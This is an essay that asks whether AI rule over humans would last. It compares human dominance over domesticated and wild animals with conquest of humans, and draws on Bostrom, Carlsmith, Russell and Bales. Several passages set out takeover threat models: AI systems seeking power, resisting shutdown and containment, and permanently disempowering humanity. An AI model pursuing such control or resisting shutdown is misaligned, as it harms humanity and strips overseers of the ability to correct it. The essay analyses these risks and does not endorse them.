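# Human dominance over other species as a guide to whether AI rule over humans would last

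## The argument and what it claims

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One of the oldest worries in the field is AI rule, in which systems more capable than people could come to decide what happens to humanity. Unlike extinction, AI rule would leave people alive who might regain control. They might live comfortably under it, but they would no longer make the choices that shape their future.

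Human history suggests that AI rule over humans would eventually end, but human dominance over other species suggests that it would last. Rome, the Mongols and the British all lost control of peoples they had conquered, and dozens of formerly conquered peoples govern themselves today. By contrast, humans have farmed some species for thousands of years and confined many others to small parts of their former range, and no farmed, endangered or captive species has ever regained its independence.

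Both answers use the same forecasting method. To judge how a new case will turn out, a forecaster assigns it to a set of past cases, called the reference class, and counts how often the outcome occurred among them. That frequency is the base rate. For example, if a commuter's 8:15 train ran late on 20 of the last 200 weekdays, the base rate is 10 percent. But suppose it is snowing this morning, and the train ran late on six of the ten snowy days among those 200. The base rate for snowy days is 60 percent. Today's train belongs to both classes. The commuter should give more weight to the snowy days because snow causes delays, but ten days is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be 40 or 80 percent.

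AI rule has never happened, so it has no obvious reference class. The species comparison judges how long it would last from humanity's record with other animals, and the conquest comparison from the record of humans ruling other humans. The two give nearly opposite base rates. Counting more cases will not settle which to trust, because that depends on which record shares the causes that would make AI rule last or fail.

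### The second species argument

The comparison with animals is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under the title *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and expected the machines to treat them kindly, since machines would depend on human care. (The letter still ended with a call for war on all machines.)

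The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could similarly come to depend on a machine that surpasses them. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari took human treatment of less intelligent animals as the best available, though imperfect, model of how superior beings might treat humans. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

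Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, used a version of this argument with chimpanzees at least three times in 2026. In July, during a conversation at a Tesla factory described in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether humans would really lose control within ten years. Musk thought humans were unlikely to keep control and, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), found it "hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reported in Chinese that Musk added, in a programme that aired in October, that AI might have little interest in ruling people, much as people seldom bother with chimpanzees in the forest. In an earlier, bleaker version, quoted in Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk said that once humans became much smarter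 than other primates, humans pushed all the others into a very small habitat.

The list below sets out the steps behind these remarks, combining Ngo's version with the outline in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). That page is by AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk.

1. Humans dominate other animals. Where people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
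2. Humans owe that position mainly to their intelligence, which lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology.
3. AI systems will become much more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems will act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals, and the goals will conflict with human ones.
5. So AI systems would gain control of humanity's future.

The animals appear only in the first two steps. AI Impacts' outline goes straight from the third step to the conclusion. Ngo is right to put the fourth step between them, because a system with no large-scale goals would have no use for control over anyone, however clever it was. Ngo claims only a significant chance of this outcome if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it, which is a weaker claim than the list suggests.

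Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied by returning to the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not help the chimpanzees. The reply works because the argument needs only an intelligence gap, meaning a difference in the abilities to learn, plan, invent and coordinate, and these abilities need not add up to a single quantity.

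Even people who take the argument seriously, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, do not treat it as a proof. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called the chimpanzee version "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a gap in intelligence does not always bring control. Human control over other species also has limits, and scholars dispute whether intelligence is the best explanation of it. Most important to Carlsmith, humans will control much of the process that produces advanced AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Three years later, Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species, and one conclusion, that this is scary. Carlsmith defended this version, including the line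 "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", only as a prompt for intuition.

The point about steering is a good reason to think that humans might avoid AI rule, but a much weaker reason to think that they could end it. Once AI systems had taken control, the builders' only remaining advantage would be whatever they had already built into the systems, such as some concern for people. That concern could greatly improve how the systems treated humans, as in Butler's comparison with horses and dogs, but it would not give humans any way to overrule the systems.

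### Gaining control and keeping it

The five steps conclude that the more intelligent party gains control, but they don't address how long that control lasts. The claim that the weaker party never recovers is separate, though discussions of AI risk often treat the two as one. AI Impacts' outline, for instance, moves in a single step from humans losing control over the future to the future losing most of its value. That follows only if the loss of control lasts, or if AI systems do irreversible damage before it ends.

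The first claim does not imply the second, as Mongol rule in China shows. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279, but Chinese rebels drove their dynasty out of its capital in 1368. Whatever advantage let the Mongols conquer the country was not enough to keep them in power for even a century.

Carlsmith's 2021 report separates the claims more clearly than most. Its case for catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. The first three are that powerful planning systems will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look safe enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Permanence enters only with the fifth, which is that this power-seeking will scale up to "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity.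 The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the first four and still think that people would regain control after a decade of severe harm.

Carlsmith supports the step from the fourth premise to the fifth by contrasting power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it, whereas power-seeking systems would resist, and with more intelligence than the people trying to contain them. Bostrom made the same point about animals in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reason to flick the off switch on humanity, but they never did because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent system would be better at that than humans are. Russell compares hoping to simply switch such a system off to hoping to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program,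 by just putting stones on the right squares.

This is the best argument for permanent AI rule in the second species literature. On this argument, systems that could gain control would need little more to keep it, since both take the same abilities. But the argument holds only while the gap in abilities lasts and the ruling systems have some reason to keep control.

An AI system's reason for controlling people could disappear as it became more capable. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, identifies two motives for control: to use people's labour, and to stop them from shutting the system down or building a rival. A weak system could not act on either motive, and a very strong one might have neither, because it could do the work better itself and humans would pose little threat to it. Control would then be useful only at intermediate capabilities, which Bales calls the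 Goldilocks zone. A system might enter that zone, disempower humanity, grow further and then stop controlling people, particularly if its goals were too narrow to require the resources of a whole civilisation.

Bales offers this as a possibility, in a footnote, and puts no odds on it. Nor is it wholly reassuring, since systems that strong might change the world drastically for purposes that have nothing to do with people. Still, it is enough to show that takeover and permanence can come apart. The probability of lasting AI rule is a product:

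P(lasting AI rule) = P(takeover) × P(no recovery, given takeover)

Here "takeover" means one that humanity survives. The chance of lasting AI rule is the chance of takeover multiplied by the chance that humans would never recover from it. Someone who puts these at 20 percent and 50 percent should therefore put lasting AI rule at 10 percent. The second species argument bears on the chance of takeover, and estimating the chance that it would be permanent requires different evidence. Published estimates often give only the product. Carlsmith's overall figure, about 5 percent in April 2021 and above 10 percent from May 2022, is the probability that all six of his premises hold, and those premises already include permanence.

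### Standing, recovery and granted protection

If AI systems lost interest in people and left them alone, whether humans had recovered would depend on what they needed to get back. Bales helps to clarify this by distinguishing two meanings of "power".

One party has power *over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do what the other would not otherwise do. Such power is not always bad. A basketball coach sets the training and picks the positions, but the players consent and the coach acts for their good. Bales calls the power domination when it is illegitimate, for example because the stronger party can use it against the weaker one's interests. This definition requires only the ability to use the power, so a master who never gives an order still dominates.

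Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and above all to build a good life. Someone can gain it without taking power from anyone else, whereas gaining power *over* others always means dominating someone. When a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, for example, both the researcher and the patients gain power to do many things. Bales uses this distinction to expose a bad argument for expecting human disempowerment, that because AI systems will gain power, humans must lose it. That would follow if the power were power over others. But AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that reasoning concerns power to get things done.

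The same distinction separates two ways a weaker party's situation can improve, recovery and granted protection. A group's standing is its ability to defend its interests against a stronger party, either through its own power or through rights it can itself enforce. Standing limits the stronger party's power over the group, and recovery is the return of standing after the group has lost it. Granted protection is safety that the stronger party gives and could withdraw. It can greatly increase what the weaker party has the power to do, but it does not change the stronger party's power over it.

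A silverback mountain gorilla in a national park can defend its family against a leopard or a rival male, but it has no such power against humans. It could injure a tourist, but it cannot stop a government from moving the park boundary or a donor from cutting the rangers' pay. Its safety depends on protection that humans grant, such as rangers cutting poachers' snares and vets treating sick animals. If that protection worked so well that the number of gorillas in the park doubled in thirty years, more infants would survive and more families would find food, so the gorillas would have gained power to live as gorillas do. Humans could still clear the forest the next year. The rise in numbers would be welcome, but it would not be recovery, which would require the gorillas to be able to hold the forest against people who wanted it or to enforce a right to it themselves.

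Citizens have means of their own to use against a stronger state, while gorillas have nothing comparable to use against humans. Citizens can vote, sue, strike, emigrate and, as a last resort, revolt, and governments know it. This difference is a reply to the possible objection that nearly everyone depends on some stronger party's restraint, as a citizen who is no match for the army depends on the state's.

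Writers on AI sometimes describe granted protection without saying that it is granted. Russell does say so, remarking that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it". Musk was more optimistic in February 2026. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that humans are not expanding the chimpanzees' territory, Musk answered that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have chosen not to, and have made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too, and Musk said he hoped for more, an AI with the right values that would care about expanding human civilisation. Humans would live far better under such an AI than on a reserve, but the AI would still be granting them that life, so on these definitions they would have no more standing than the chimpanzees. The same is true of people whom Bales's very strong systems had left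 alone, because the systems could start giving them orders again whenever they had a reason to.

Humans under AI rule would lose more than other species lost to humans. Gorillas and the ancestors of cattle lost their independence, since they had once lived without another species deciding, on purpose, where they could live and whether they could breed. Humans would lose that independence and also their dominant position, which no other species has held, as none ever ruled humans or the Earth. The animal record can therefore offer evidence about whether a species regains its independence, but it contains no case of a species that dominated the others in the human way and then lost that position, so it gives no base rate for a return to dominance. Humanity would count as having recovered if it governed itself on part of the Earth and could hold that part against AI systems that wanted it, even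 if it never became the most powerful party again.

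## Domesticated animals: control through breeding and dependence

People have kept cattle for about 10,000 years, many times longer than any empire has lasted. Part of the reason is that domestication changes animals' bodies and instincts, whereas conquest mostly doesn't change people's. The grandchildren of a conquered people are as capable of revolt as their grandparents were, but a modern dairy cow is much worse at living without people than its wild ancestor, the aurochs, was.

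Domestication begins when animals live in a setting that people have made, such as a village, a pen or a fenced pasture. People then come to decide which animals breed, or at least which live long enough to breed. They kill the aggressive ones, and nervous ones escape over the fence, so calm animals leave most of the offspring and each generation is a little easier to handle. Meanwhile, the skills of a wild animal matter less because people supply food and keep wolves away. Eventually the herd may be unable to sustain itself without people. In that case, a few animals may escape and survive for a while, but their line dies out.

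These steps reinforce one another, since tame animals are easier to pen and penned animals are easier to breed. But they don't always come in the same order, and some species never reach the last one.

### Three routes into domestication

In 2012 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder described three routes by which animals came under human control: commensal, prey and directed. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) sorts about thirty species by these routes.

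On the commensal route, animals began living near people without anyone trying to catch them. Wolves probably came to human camps for scraps, and wildcats came to early villages for the mice in the grain stores. The animals least inclined to flee or bite gained the most, so a calmer population grew up around people. Humans began to confine and breed these animals only later.

The prey route began with hunting. Hunters in the Near East seem to have thinned the wild herds and then started to manage the animals that were left. By about 10,000 years ago they were killing mainly young males and sparing females, which kept births up. Later, people also controlled the animals' food and mating. Larson and Fuller suggest that people may have wanted only to secure a shrinking supply of meat.

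Only the directed route began with a plan to domesticate. People who already had herds could imagine a tame version of another wild animal, and they set out to domesticate horses, donkeys and camels for transport. People domesticated many small pets this way too. According to Larson and Fuller, the world's pet hamsters descend from one pair of siblings captured in the Syrian desert in 1930.

Humans gained lasting control over several of the oldest domestic species without intending to, and some of those species first approached people on their own. AI rule could also begin with help that people were glad to accept.

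The early terms of such an arrangement also don't show what the later ones will be. Chickens descend from red junglefowl, which moved towards people when farmers in South-East Asia began growing rice on dry fields. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that it then took more than 500 years for chickens to become part of the human diet. Many chickens are now raised for meat in broiler sheds.

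Domestication dates are still being revised, especially for dogs. DOL's *Cachorro com mais de 15 mil anos é descoberto na Turquia* (2026) describes 15,800-year-old dog remains from Turkey. Tierwelt's *Hunde in der Steinzeit* (2026) covers a study in *Nature* which found that a largely uniform dog population lived across Eurasia 14,300 years ago. Both dates are well before farming began. Larson and Fuller dated chicken domestication to at least 4,000 years ago, based on bones from the Indus Valley, but in 2022 the archaeologist Joris Peters and colleagues found the oldest secure bones in central Thailand and dated them to about 3,500 years ago. The table combines these dates with rough current populations, with livestock numbers based on counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

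| Animal | Route | Domestic for at least (years) | Alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Commensal | 15,800 | 700 million or more |
| Sheep | Prey | 10,000 | 1.3 billion |
| Cattle | Prey | 10,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Chicken | Commensal | 3,500 | 27 billion |

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of "domestic" should include human control. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares about fifty published definitions. Some require one species to control the other, some require a benefit to humans or to the animal, and many require neither. Lord and colleagues leave out control and call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment.

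That definition is counterintuitive, since it probably makes bed bugs domestic but not horses, but it separates control from dependence, which people usually conflate. Between 76 and 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They roam streets and rubbish dumps and choose their own mates, yet they depend on human leftovers. People have controlled the breeding of horses for thousands of years, but herds that get loose can do perfectly well on their own. Broiler chickens, bred for meat, are both controlled and dependent. Dependence keeps a population tied to humans even when nobody is watching it, whereas an owner has to keep working to maintain control.

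### The fox experiment

The best-known experiment in breeding animals for tameness began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Experimenters put a hand into each cage and watched how the fox reacted. They bred only the friendliest foxes, about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*.

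After about ten generations, Belyaev's foxes sought human attention, whining and wagging their tails when people approached. The review *Being a Dog* reports that their blood also contained much less of the stress hormone cortisol than that of unselected foxes. Some had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these. Belyaev concluded that selecting for tameness alone produces the "domestication syndrome", the set of traits that Charles Darwin noticed across many domestic species.

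The experiment began with foxes whose ancestors had already been bred on farms, although it became famous as a rerun of domestication from the beginning. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes back to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding them for fur since the 1880s. Photographs from the 1920s show people there holding and feeding friendly foxes, and white patches and floppy ears were already present. These extra traits were also less common in the experiment than the popular story implies. White patches appeared in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones. Ears stayed floppy unusually long at nearly the same rate in both groups, 0.23 and 0.17 percent. Because both groups descended from few animals, chance could have produced even large genetic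 differences between them.

Other researchers defended the syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the critics' points about the foxes' origin but calls their criteria too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts Zeder's reply that finding the traits in the Canadian foxes cannot count against the syndrome. Those foxes had lived under human selection for decades, so they may have acquired it earlier.

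Tameness matters far more than floppy ears to whether human control lasts, and even critics of Belyaev's fox experiment agree that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour. But taming them took longer than the experiment alone suggests. The foxes came from some seventy years of captive breeding, and ten generations of selection were enough to amplify friendliness that was already there. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the project ended.

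Tameness also did not remove the foxes' ability to live without humans. Lord and colleagues (2025) note that foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild. Making a population docile does not by itself make it dependent, and dependence can take much longer to produce.

A ruler that bred humans this way would need 250 to 300 years for ten generations. Few human empires have kept any policy consistent for that long. An AI system might last longer, or it might edit genes directly and avoid the delay.

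### Smaller brains

Domestic animals are often said to be less intelligent than their wild relatives. If domestication reduces intelligence, it would widen the gap that let humans take control. Biologists usually measure brain size rather than intelligence, because skulls are easier to collect than test results. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022) describe relatively smaller brains as typical of domestic animals in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*. *Cranial volume and palate length of cats* found smaller braincases in domestic cats than in European and African wildcats.

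However, it is unclear how much domestication reduces brain size. Older studies put the reduction in pigs at 30 to 40 percent, but *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* used 92 adult skulls and found 18 percent. Lord and colleagues reviewed the other species in 2019 and thought that only the pig evidence was solid. Comparing dogs with today's wolves can mislead because those wolves are not the ancestors of dogs. The domestic rabbits in one study weighed four times as much as the wild ones, which by itself lowers the ratio of brain to body. Belyaev's selected foxes showed no reduction. Dogs do have relatively small brains, but *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* found that this is not unique in the dog family, so domestication may not be a uniquely powerful cause.

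Whether the reduction in brain size from domestication lasts after animals escape seems to depend on the species and where they end up. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues found that it had reversed in feral mink (*Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, 2023). But the brains of Australia's feral pigs shrank further, perhaps because food and water were scarce.

Even the largest of these estimates would not explain why domestic animals stay under human power. Wild boar have full-sized brains and no more power against humans than pigs do. Aurochs also had full-sized brains, and the last one died in Poland in 1627. An 18 percent difference in brain volume is trivial compared with the gap between any of these animals and humans. If domestication made animals less intelligent, it did so after humans already had power over them.

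### Whether abundance is success

Humans, livestock and pets make up 94 percent of the weight of all mammals on Earth, according to Lord and colleagues' 2025 paper. That figure is based on a 2023 estimate by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, which put livestock at about 630 million tonnes and wild land mammals at about 20 million. *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) observed that no domestic species had yet gone extinct, while species in general were disappearing 100 to 1,000 times faster than the historical background rate.

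Some writers think domestication benefited the animals. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argued that the ancestors of dogs, sheep and cattle in effect chose domestication, because the ones that attached themselves to people left more descendants. His argument has some merit. The commensal route did begin with animals approaching people, and dogs now outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one. Cattle number 1.5 billion, while the wild aurochs they descend from are extinct. Since humans were going to clear the forests anyway, joining them may have been the animals' best option.

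Domestication multiplied the number of animals, but that number is a poor guide to how any one of them fares. Broiler chickens usually live about six weeks. Lord and colleagues note that breeders have increased their growth so much that the birds have trouble reproducing unless farmers carefully manage their feed. A well-kept pet dog has gained a great deal from its ancestors' move into human camps, but it would be odd to say the same of broilers just because there are more of them.

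Neither the chicken nor the dog has any standing. The number of chickens depends on human demand. If people switched to beans, farmers would stop hatching chicks and the world's chicken population would fall by billions within months. The dog's comfort depends on its owner and on laws that other humans wrote and enforce. Budiansky's argument may be right about survival and still give no reason to expect recovery.

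### Animals that got away

Some domestic animals have left human care and continued to live without it. *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*, a paper on insect farming, cites such feral populations as evidence that domestication can be reversed. If any farmed species has regained its independence, it should be among these feral animals.

Dingoes have gone furthest towards independence from people. They descend from domestic dogs that people took to Australia thousands of years ago, and they have evolved to live without human food or shelter. So dependence can end, even after it has become part of an animal's biology. But dingoes could not keep the land that people wanted for sheep. Australian farmers still shoot, trap and poison them, and a fence more than 5,000 kilometres long keeps them out of the main sheep country in the south-east.

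Horses never lost the ability to live without humans, which made it easier for mustangs, the free-roaming horses of the American West, to return to the wild. In 2025 the US Bureau of Land Management estimated that about 73,000 wild horses and burros lived on the public land it manages, nearly three times as many as it thinks the land can support. The bureau rounds them up with helicopters, treats some mares with contraceptives and keeps more than 60,000 animals in corrals and rented pastures. Congress passed a law protecting mustangs from private hunters in 1971, after a public campaign, and could repeal it.

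Feral pigs are the strongest challenge to the claim that no species has recovered. Several million of them live in the United States, where they do an estimated $800 million of damage a year. They thrive despite intensive culling because they breed quickly, learn to avoid traps and hide in thick cover. Every attempt to clear them from the American mainland has so far failed.

Feral pigs have not survived every eradication campaign elsewhere. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, hunters with traps, dogs and helicopters killed the entire population of about 5,000 pigs in little more than a year, ending in 2006. Mainland pigs survive partly because people won't pay for a campaign on that scale, and partly because some hunters like having them around. Being too expensive to exterminate is better than living only with human permission, and it is the closest domesticated animals have come to regaining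 independence. It still falls far short, because feral pigs cannot hold even one valley against people determined to clear it. The equivalent for humans under AI rule would be surviving as fugitives.

### When engines replaced horses

Feral animals left human control while people still had uses for their kind, but horses show what can happen when the use disappears. In the late 1910s the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, which pulled most of its ploughs and delivery wagons. Tractors and trucks then replaced them, and by 1960 about 3 million remained, a fall of almost 90 percent.

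Most of the decline happened without any campaign against horses. Owners bred fewer foals and did not replace animals that died. They also sold many for slaughter, and canneries made some of these into dog food. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of US cropland was used to grow feed for horses and mules. Farmers gradually switched that land to food for people and other livestock, even though horses had worked it for generations.

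Horses survived as a species because people liked riding. Recent industry estimates put the US population at around 7 million, and most of those horses are kept for recreation, racing or shows. Many of them probably live better than a carthorse did in 1910. So when the exploitation of horses ended, owners chose to slaughter some in large numbers and keep others in comfort.

### Factory farming as a model of permanent rule

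In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubted that such a state could last for ever, partly because an oppressed population would keep evolving ways to resist. As a counterexample, a commenter said that humans arguably already run a global totalitarian state for factory-farmed animals, and could probably keep it going for ever.

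Miller replied that it would not last thousands of generations. People want meat, and the animals' suffering is only a by-product of getting it. Since human technology improves much faster than farm animals change, people will eventually grow meat without raising animals. An AI powerful enough to impose a world state to exploit human labour would likewise find something more efficient than humans. On this view, the real danger is extinction, and lasting subjection is unlikely.

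The reply is right about exploitation in the long run, and the American horse is good evidence for this. But the reply may be wrong about the timing, because technology can make exploitation more profitable for a long time before making it pointless. The world's chicken flock has grown about sevenfold since 1961 because better breeds, drugs and sheds made chicken cheaper. Meat grown from cells has been on sale since 2020, but it has barely reduced the number of animals on farms.

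A ruler might also keep its subjects for reasons other than their work. Another commenter in the same thread imagined a world government that genetically engineers people to be docile, much as Belyaev bred his foxes. Miller asked why anyone would maintain a population of submissive humans when machines could do whatever was wanted. That is a fair question about labour, but people kept several million horses after tractors arrived because they enjoyed them, and they keep cats that catch nothing. An AI system could keep humans because it liked them or was curious about them, or, as Bales's account of control suggests, to stop them from building a rival.

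For recovery, the most important weakness in Miller's argument is that owners would lose their reason to exploit the animals, but the animals would gain no means to resist their owners. They may even be worse placed, because an owner who needs a herd has to keep it alive. Humans whose labour had lost its value would face the same problem. If cultured beef and milk replaced cattle, people would still decide how many cows to keep and on which land, as they did with carthorses in 1920.

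## Wild animals: losses as a side effect and recoveries by permission

Unlike cattle and carthorses, most wild animals have nothing that people want except the place where they live, and people usually harm them while trying to do something else. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat harms the frogs there without any hostility towards them. More than half of the world's bird species are in decline, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's release *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The Wildlife Society says the main cause is habitat loss from farming and logging.

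People also carry species to places where the local animals have no defence against them. The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably hidden in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, found that introduced species had played a part in 60 percent of recorded extinctions.

Hunting is more deliberate, but hunters want meat, hides or oil, and rarely want the species to vanish. The American wolf bounties were one exception, since they were meant to exterminate wolves. Still, people did most of the damage without any hostility. An AI system could likewise ruin people just by taking land, water or energy for its own projects.

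### The loss of the large mammals

Humans probably drove large mammals to extinction long before anyone farmed. About 50,000 years ago, 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more lived on Earth, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a relative of the wombat as heavy as a rhinoceros. Eleven survive. In a 2024 review, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 extinct species of large mammal in all, and concluded that humans were the main cause and climate mattered little.

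The best evidence that people contributed to these extinctions is the timing. Australia lost most of its largest animals about 40,000 years ago or earlier, the Americas lost theirs towards the end of the last ice age, and Madagascar lost its own within the last 2,000 years or so. In each place the losses followed the arrival of people. Ground sloths died out on the American mainland as the ice age ended, but on Cuba and Hispaniola, which people reached later, they lived on for thousands of years through the same warming. Most of these animals' lineages had also survived many earlier swings between cold and warm periods.

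North America is a harder case, because people spread across it while the climate was changing quickly. Archaeologists have found fewer than twenty widely accepted sites there where people killed mammoths or other extinct giants. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the animals' decline tracked climate better than it tracked human numbers. Climate may well have worsened the losses in the north, but it doesn't explain the losses on islands.

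The hunters may not have noticed that they were driving a species to extinction. Suppose a population of 100,000 mammoths can grow by at most 2 percent a year, and hunters kill 3 percent. The population then shrinks by 1 percent a year. Someone who hunted for thirty years would see it fall by about a quarter, and could easily blame bad luck. After 700 years, fewer than 100 mammoths would be left.

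### What the modern figures measure

The IUCN's Red List is the standard catalogue of extinction risk. The update of 3 December 2026 covers 180,090 species and classes 50,633 as threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). Threatened species are those listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. The total is probably far too low, especially for insects, plants and fungi, because most known species have not yet been assessed, according to Our World in Data's *Number of species threatened with extinction* (2025).

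The number of species listed as threatened also rises as assessors examine more species. The Serbian broadcaster RTS's *Број угрожених врста порастао за 10.000 за пет година* reported an increase of almost 10,000 in five years, but the threatened share of assessed species has barely changed. It was 27 percent in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019), and is 28 percent now. By 2019, assessors had recorded 873 extinctions since 1500, less than 1 percent of the species assessed. So most assessed species have survived human dominance so far, many of them in smaller numbers and on less land.

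Weight gives a better idea of how much wildlife has gone. In 2025 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues extended their estimates of mammal biomass back to 1850, when wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while humans and their domestic mammals have grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Large or very common animals make up most of the biomass, though, so rare ones can disappear with little effect on the total. White-tailed deer, which do well around American suburbs, make up roughly a tenth of the weight of all wild land mammals.

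The Living Planet Index, which the conservation charity WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London, fell by 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. The index averages the proportional changes in almost 35,000 monitored populations of vertebrates, so this does not mean that 73 percent of wild animals have disappeared, as people often assume. If one population fell from 100 frogs to 10 while another stayed at 10,000, the index would fall by 68 percent, because it uses a geometric mean, although less than 1 percent of the frogs had gone. The average is also sensitive to extreme cases. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues showed that fewer than 3 percent of populations accounted for the entire decline reported at the time, and that without them the trend was slightly upward.

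### Rebounds and the decisions behind them

Some populations have grown again after people changed their behaviour. The University of Cambridge's *Conservation efforts are bringing species back from the brink* describes a review of more than 67,000 animal species that attributed many such rebounds to conservation work, although six times as many species are declining as improving.

Whalers had reduced the humpback whales that breed off Brazil to about 450 by the 1950s. There are now about 25,000, close to the number before whaling. The International Whaling Commission, whose member governments set whaling rules, banned humpback hunting in the 1960s. In 1982 it voted to suspend all commercial whaling, and the University of Cambridge links the return of both humpback and blue whales to that moratorium. By then other oils had replaced whale oil for most purposes, so most governments gave up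 little by suspending whaling.

The protection has always been incomplete. Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere after the Second World War but reported fewer than 3,000. A member country can exempt itself from the moratorium by objecting to it. Norway did so and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Its catch includes sei whales, which the IUCN moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in December 2026. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reported that the sei whale population had grown from about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to about 45,000. Both figures are estimates, and the population may still be 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level.

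American bison fell from tens of millions to fewer than 1,000 by the late 1880s, mostly because hunters killed them to sell the hides for leather. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter, but only as a way to starve the Plains nations onto reservations. A few ranchers kept small herds, and in 1894 Congress made it a crime to kill the animals in Yellowstone National Park. North America now has roughly 400,000 bison, most of them livestock on ranches.

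Yellowstone's wild bison herd numbers about 5,000. In hard winters some walk downhill into Montana, where ranchers fear they will give cattle brucellosis, a disease that causes miscarriages. Under an agreement reached in 2000, officials drive bison back into the park, capture them or send them to slaughter, and hunters shoot others near the boundary. In the winter of 2022–23 hunters and officials removed more than 1,500, about a quarter of the herd. The bison have had legal protection for more than 130 years, but it still depends on whether they are inside the park.

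The grey wolf shows how quickly protection can change. American governments paid people to kill wolves for about three centuries, until few were left in the lower 48 states outside northern Minnesota. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to kill them in most circumstances, and in 1995 and 1996 federal biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone. The lower 48 states now have more than 6,000 wolves.

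In 2011 Congress used a budget bill to end federal protection for wolves in Montana and Idaho, and barred the courts from reviewing the decision. Wolves lost federal protection more broadly in January 2021. The next month hunters in Wisconsin killed 218 wolves in less than three days, against a quota of 119. A year later a federal judge restored protection there. In Europe, wolves had spread back into Germany from Poland on their own, but in 2025 the European Union weakened the species' legal protection.

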